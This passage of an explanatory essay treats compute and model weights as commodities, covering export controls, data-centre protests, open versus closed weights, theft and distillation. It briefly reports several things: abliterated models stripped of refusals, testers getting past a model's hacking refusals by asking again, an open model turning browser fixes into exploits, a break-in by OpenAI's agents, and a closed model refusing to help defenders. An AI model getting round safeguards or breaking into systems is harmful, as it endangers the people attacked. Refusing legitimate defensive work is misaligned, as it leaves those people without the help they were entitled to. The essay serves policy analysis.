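The policy has changed several times since. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell China the H20, another chip that Nvidia had made to comply with the rules. That summer it agreed to allow sales, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. Chinese officials, who wanted companies to use domestic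 chips, discouraged them from buying the H20.

A Chinese lab could offer the full price and still not get the chips because officials in Washington or Beijing objected. The CFTC calls compute a "geopolitically sensitive commodity" and asks whether people who trade in it should therefore get special warnings. Oil is politically sensitive too, so political control does not make something a fictitious commodity, but it does mean that a purely economic model would misjudge who gets compute and at what price.

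The original controls were also stricter about exporting chips than about renting out time on them. Chinese companies that could not import a chip could often rent one in a data centre in another country. A government that mainly wants to control what people do with compute has to watch rentals as well as shipments.

The controls' effect on safety is uncertain. In the race model, a longer lead over Chinese labs would let American ones take more precautions. But the controls may also make each side more determined to beat the other. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. The controls also do not lengthen one American lab's lead over another, and an American lab does not have to show that it tests its models properly before it buys chips.

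### Is opposition to data centres a counter-movement?

Residents in many places have organised against new data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, had counted $64 billion of blocked or delayed projects in the United States by early 2025. In August that year, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project after residents objected to the amount of water and power it would use. People living near the first Colossus in Memphis protested against pollution from its gas turbines, and the civil rights organisation NAACP announced in June 2025 that it intended to sue. Anthropic has rented that data centre's full capacity since May 2026.

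Local opposition to data centres fits Polanyi's account of land quite well. He expected resistance to come from the people most directly affected, and data centres have united neighbours who disagree about most other things. They want to protect their air, water, surroundings and electricity bills, and the price of compute only partly reflects harm to these. But some opponents would be happy for the same data centre to be built in the next county. Fraser's warning about protection applies to them, because a wealthy community that blocks a data centre may pass the noise and pollution to a poorer one.

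Her work also helps explain why these protests have been easier to organise than protests against unsafe models. As Grabher summarises her argument, factory workers could resist the market because industry brought them together in one place, whereas many companies now earn money without large workforces or factories. Grabher adds that people who work through digital platforms, or use them, also benefit from them, so the two sides are harder to tell apart. A data centre, by contrast, is a large building in one place, so its neighbours can meet, attend a council hearing and stop a permit. The future victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model live all over the world and do not know they will be victims, and many of them use AI every day and like it.

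The protests mostly win the kind of protection protesters ask for. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, help bring new power generation online and use less electricity when demand peaks, IBTimes UK reports. The company was still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres. If Anthropic keeps these promises, its neighbours may pay less for electricity. But the promises don't change how long it tests a model or what it lets the model do, and a data centre that meets every environmental rule can still run a dangerous model.

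The protests could still affect safety indirectly by making compute scarcer. If every lab has to wait longer for chips, researchers have more time to find problems before the next generation of models arrives. But scarcity also increases competition for chips within each lab, and safety teams may lose out. Companies can also build in countries where residents have less power to object. The overall effect on safety could go either way, and it would be a side effect of decisions about water and zoning.

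Some politicians have tried to join the two causes. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. A moratorium would slow AI without anyone having to decide which models are dangerous. That makes it simple to enforce, but it would also stop plenty of harmless work. Labs could still train models in their existing data centres.

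The Ten Hours Act regulated what happened inside mills, whereas most opponents of data centres are trying to decide where the centres are built. Governments could take a more direct approach, like the Act's, by attaching safety conditions to the use of compute. For instance, they could require suppliers to report very large training runs or to check that a customer has had its safeguards tested. The Commerce Department proposed a limited version in January 2024, under which American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

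Concentrated supply would make such rules easier to enforce, since officials would only have to watch a few companies with very large data centers. It would also create a conflict of interest, because Google and Amazon would collect sensitive information about the training plans of competing labs. Google, Meta and SpaceX also train models on compute they own, so the rules would have to cover the compute a company uses itself as well as the compute it sells.

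## Why do model weights not behave like an ordinary commodity?

An hour of chip time can be used only once, and a lab that wants more has to pay for more chips. But a lab can run the model weights it produces with that time a billion times without wearing them out, and another copy costs almost nothing. Once strangers have a copy, nobody can get it back. A lab that sold its weights would soon compete with its own customers, so labs either keep them secret and rent out access, or give them away. The best downloadable weights are roughly three to seven months behind the best secret ones. A closed lab's precautions therefore give others time to prepare, but may not keep a dangerous ability out of reach for long.

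### What labs sell and what they give away

When a customer uses Claude or ChatGPT, the model runs on servers that the lab controls or rents, and the customer receives only the answers. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several other arrangements. A lab can keep a model entirely to itself, or let customers fine-tune it (adjust it for their own purposes) while the weights stay on the lab's servers. It can also publish the weights, with or without the training data and code. Most models that people call open source come with the weights but not the data and code, and some licences restrict what users may do with them.

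Free models, even ones that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, help companies that sell or rent chips, because nobody can run a model without compute. Nvidia and Microsoft were among the first 25 signatories of a July 2026 letter that urged the US government not to restrict downloadable models prematurely. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares these models with the open-source software that supports most of the internet. None of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, although Google and OpenAI signed later. Developers of open models can also charge for hosting them, but any cloud company can download the same weights and undercut the developer's price.

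### A comparison with land, labour, money and compute

| | Land | Labour | Money | Compute | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people produce it for sale? | No | No | No | Mostly | They produce it for profit but rarely sell it |
| Does use consume it? | Sometimes, as when farming exhausts soil | Yes, a day's work is gone | No, it passes to someone else | Yes, an hour on a chip is gone | No |
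| What does another copy cost? | Nobody can copy it | Nobody can copy it | Very little for the issuer | The price of more chips and power | The price of storage and a download |
| What keeps others out? | Title deeds and fences | The worker's right to refuse | Banks, and laws against forgery | Locked buildings and passwords | Mainly secrecy and computer security |
| Can the supplier take it back? | Only by agreement or through a court | A worker can quit but not recover the hours | A court can order repayment | The supplier can cut off future hours | Hosted access, yes; published or stolen copies, no |
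| Who bears the harm? | Neighbours and later generations | Workers and their families | Debtors, savers and sound businesses | People near data centres | Often strangers, such as victims of a cyberattack |

Polanyi defined a commodity as something produced for sale. Model weights fit that definition better than land or labour do, but labs rarely sell them, so "asset", Grabher's term for platform data, describes them better. Jessop's argument about knowledge also applies to weights, because models learn from text and code that millions of people wrote for other reasons, and what the models have learned is scarce mainly because labs keep it secret.

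Weights differ from compute most in how easily they can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which someone could copy in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A single server with eight modern AI chips has enough memory to run the model, though training it may have taken thousands of chips for months. Export controls on chips can therefore make it much harder to train a frontier model, but they do less to stop a small group from running a model it already has.

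The law protects model weights rather poorly compared with land. To patent an invention, a company has to publish how it works. Copyright may not apply, because no human author chose the numbers. Trade secret law lets a lab sue a thief, but the protection generally ends once the secret is public.

Competitors can also copy some of a model's ability from the answers its lab sells. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, without needing the stronger model's weights. Dario Amodei claims this can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation, and some critics of Amodei's position call distillation a legitimate technique. Labs can make it harder by hiding a model's reasoning or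 blocking suspicious accounts, but they can't prevent it completely while still selling useful answers.

### Publishing is a one-way choice

If a lab finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model, it can change the filters or withdraw the model the same day. If the weights are public, websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take them down, which stops many casual users. But Bengio and colleagues point out that determined people can still get copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also can't make anyone install a repaired version.

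Users can remove the safeguards too. Some people distribute "abliterated" models, which they have modified to remove the tendency to refuse. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that this makes a model more willing to answer but no more capable. Sometimes users can get past refusals without modifying the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

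A lab that can't undo a release has more reason to wait before releasing a model. Suppose the lab in the earlier example is considering publishing its weights. It thinks there is a 10% chance that attackers could do serious harm with the model. On a common scale, it values the benefit to society of a harmless model at 10 and the damage from a dangerous one at 50. If it waits three months for tests, the benefit falls to 8. If it offers hosted access instead, the benefit is 9, because users can't inspect or change the model, but the damage is only 5, because the lab can withdraw access.

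| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | −50 | 4.0 |
| Test first, and publish only if harmless | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Offer hosted access now | 9 | −5 | 7.6 |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, but it is the worst of the three choices. Even if the tests missed half of the dangerous cases, waiting would be worth 4.7. But if the chance of danger were only 1%, publishing now would be worth 9.4, more than either alternative. Irreversibility is therefore a strong argument against publishing a model that might be dangerous, but a weak one when the model is small and almost certainly safe.

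### Who pays to prevent theft?

Theft can also make a model's weights public, and the lab cannot undo it. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, though research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers. However, Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in early 2023, when someone posted them online within about a week of Meta giving approved researchers access.

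Security is one of the few precautions that protect both revenue and the public, so competition should discourage security less than it discourages long tests. A lab may still spend too little on it. Suppose a lab faces a 5% chance of a theft that would cost it $20 billion and everyone else $80 billion, and a $1 billion security programme would halve that chance. On average, the programme would save society as a whole $2.5 billion, but only $0.5 billion of that would go to the lab, so the lab would have no financial reason to pay for it.

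A lab's financial incentive to prevent theft also depends on who the thief is. A competitor who sold access to a stolen model would take the lab's customers, but an intelligence agency that quietly used one to attack other countries might cost the lab almost nothing. The thefts that should worry the public most could therefore be among the least costly to the lab. This gives governments a reason to help labs with security, and they also hold classified information about attackers that labs cannot get on their own.

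### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate. It measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index built to compare models over time. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

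For safety, the gap between open and closed models in dangerous abilities matters more than the gap in general ability. AISI compared models on short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks, including one with 32 steps. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on the 32-step attack. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists a longer gap for cyber abilities in October than Epoch AI had found for general ability in May.

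| Source | Date | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber abilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

Open models may be further behind in hacking than in general, but these estimates use different tests and methods. They also leave out models that labs have not released, so open models are probably further behind the most capable model in existence than the estimates suggest. The trend is also uncertain. By July the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI had measured for most of 2025, but in November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter rules on renting chips in Asia and stronger defences against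 distillation could widen the general gap to nine months.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. When a closed lab finds that its model can break into networks, it can filter requests to do so and let defenders use the model to repair their software. A few months later, attackers may be able to download a similar model without filters. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

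If its open rivals kept to their schedules, the lab in the earlier example would lose about two-thirds of its 93-day lead by testing for two more months. But rivals that rely on distillation can't learn from a model until it is released. If many rivals rely on it, the lab would lose less than two-thirds of its lead by waiting.

### What open rivals do to the price of caution

Open models limit what a closed lab can charge. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on hacking tasks that both always solved. For Opus 4.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28.

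Suppose a customer can run an open model for $3 a task and thinks a closed model's answer is worth $2 more. The closed lab can charge at most $5. If compute costs it $4, it has $1 left for training, safety work and profit. If the open model improves until the closed one is worth only 50 cents more, the lab loses 50 cents on every task. It could respond by cutting its safety costs or rushing to widen its lead, and either would make it less cautious. So far, though, customers pay Anthropic well for harder tasks, according to the Vercel figures cited earlier.

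Neither the $3 nor the $5 includes the risk to third parties. Epoch AI reported in October that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers would pay the same $1,000 whether they targeted one person or everyone who had not yet updated.

A lab that hosts its model could charge more for risky uses, check who the customer is or refuse service. A developer that publishes weights can't do any of this, because it has no continuing relationship with the people who download them. It is also unclear whom the law should hold responsible when one company publishes a model, another removes its safeguards and someone else uses it for an attack.

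### Is a model an export?

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have placed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The rule created a category called 4E091 for advanced closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, so the control never had much practical effect. The department planned to publish a formal notice later, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* concluded that the category had "effectively been removed".

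The rule exempted published weights, because American export law generally does not cover information that anyone can get. A lab that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign company could have published them worldwide without one. The exemption makes sense for protecting secrets but makes little sense if the aim is to prevent misuse.

Hosted access is harder to classify, because the weights stay where they are and only questions and answers cross the border. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing capacity over a network is not an export. The June 2026 order relied on a broader reading of export law, under which the government could stop foreigners from using two Claude models. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* classifies the order as an export ban and says it followed an executive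 order of 2 June. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so no court ruled on whether an answer from a hosted model is an export.

American export law may give the government far more power over closed models than over open ones. Officials could order access to a closed model cut off within a day, but they could do nothing about an equally capable one that people had already downloaded. A lab that wanted to avoid such orders would have a reason to publish its weights.

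### What published weights are good for

Nobody can withdraw published weights, which benefits their users. A European hospital that relies on a hosted model could lose access if the US government ordered it cut off or the lab retired the model. Neither could take away an open model that the hospital runs on its own computers, and its patients' data would stay in the building. For anyone who worries that a few companies or governments will control AI, this may be the best argument for open weights.

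Outside scientists can also examine how an open model works and test it without the developer's permission, and AISI says some of its own safety research requires access to weights. When more people look for flaws, someone is more likely to find them, though Bengio and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed. Developers with little money can adapt open models to languages that large labs neglect.

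Closed models have safety problems of their own. The July letter, quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), argues that they are not inherently safe, since attackers can break into them and people can misuse them. Their filters can also hinder defenders. *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, in The Indian Express, reports that when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, a closed commercial model refused to help, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

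Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believes that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this claim overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its methods in a week. Who is right depends partly on the kind of attack. A company can repair a software flaw within days of finding it, so wide access to a capable model may well help defenders. Amodei argues that biology is different, since a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a capable attacker might need to make a virus.

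*Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Economists use the phrase for something that nobody can be prevented from using, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Published weights fit this definition almost perfectly. But attackers can't be prevented from using them either, which is why Amodei limits his praise to models that aren't dangerous. Critics accuse Anthropic of protecting its business from cheaper competition. That motive would not explain why Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese open models, since he admits the ban would shield American labs from competitors.

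### Lessons from life insurance, blood and organs

Societies often let people have something while limiting how it changes hands. *Human Values and the Market* (Zelizer, 1978) describes how many Americans in the early nineteenth century objected to life insurance because it seemed to put a price on death. Insurers overcame this partly by presenting a policy as a good father's duty to his family. The law still generally requires buyers to have a stake in the insured person staying alive, so that a stranger can't insure someone's life and then kill them for the payout.

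The dispute over blood and organs has been about payment. In *The Gift Relationship*, Richard Titmuss (1970) compared Britain's system of unpaid blood donation with the partly commercial American one. He argued that people who sold blood had a reason to hide their illnesses, so paid blood was more likely to spread hepatitis. The United States has banned the sale of organs for transplant since 1984, but it encourages people to donate them.

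A ban on payment would be useless for model weights, because a dangerous model does as much damage when someone gives it away. *Last Best Gifts* (2006), by the sociologist Kieran Healy, argues that the organisations that collect blood and organs matter more than whether donors act from generosity. When AIDS reached the American blood supply, blood banks, which depended on volunteers' goodwill, were slower to turn away high-risk donors than some commercial plasma companies were. Similarly, giving a model away is no evidence that the developer tested it well. A better guide is whom the developer depends on and whether they can insist on tests.

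Life insurance rules offer a precedent for limiting who may receive a dangerous model. The United States also restricts who may receive the most dangerous pathogens, which, like model weights, are easy to copy. Laboratories that hold these pathogens must register and get approval before sending a sample to another laboratory. A similar rule could let registered researchers and security companies hold a dangerous model's weights if they kept the weights secure. The LLaMA leak is a warning that a single careless or defiant recipient can defeat such a rule.

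The main check on models that anyone may download has to come before publication. Bengio and colleagues say developers should test these models as thoroughly as closed ones, and also test what happens when attackers retrain them and remove the protections. OpenAI did some of this testing before it published two models in August 2025, and reported that its retrained versions did not reach its thresholds for high danger. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. This can protect against harmful retraining ten times as well as safeguards added later, although the model may lose some useful knowledge.

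Regulators would then have to decide how much danger is too much. One approach is to measure marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger from what is already available. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had been downloadable for almost four weeks, so Ergo probably gave attackers little new. But if ten releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by a tenth, the chance ends up about 2.6 times as high, even though no single release looked alarming.

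All these limits work best if they cover every developer near the frontier, but the best open model is Chinese. Amodei points out in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would barely affect attackers, who are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, from any country. American law could require such tests of anyone who hosts a model in the United States, including cloud companies that offer Chinese ones. But the United States would need China's agreement to stop a Chinese lab from publishing an untested model.
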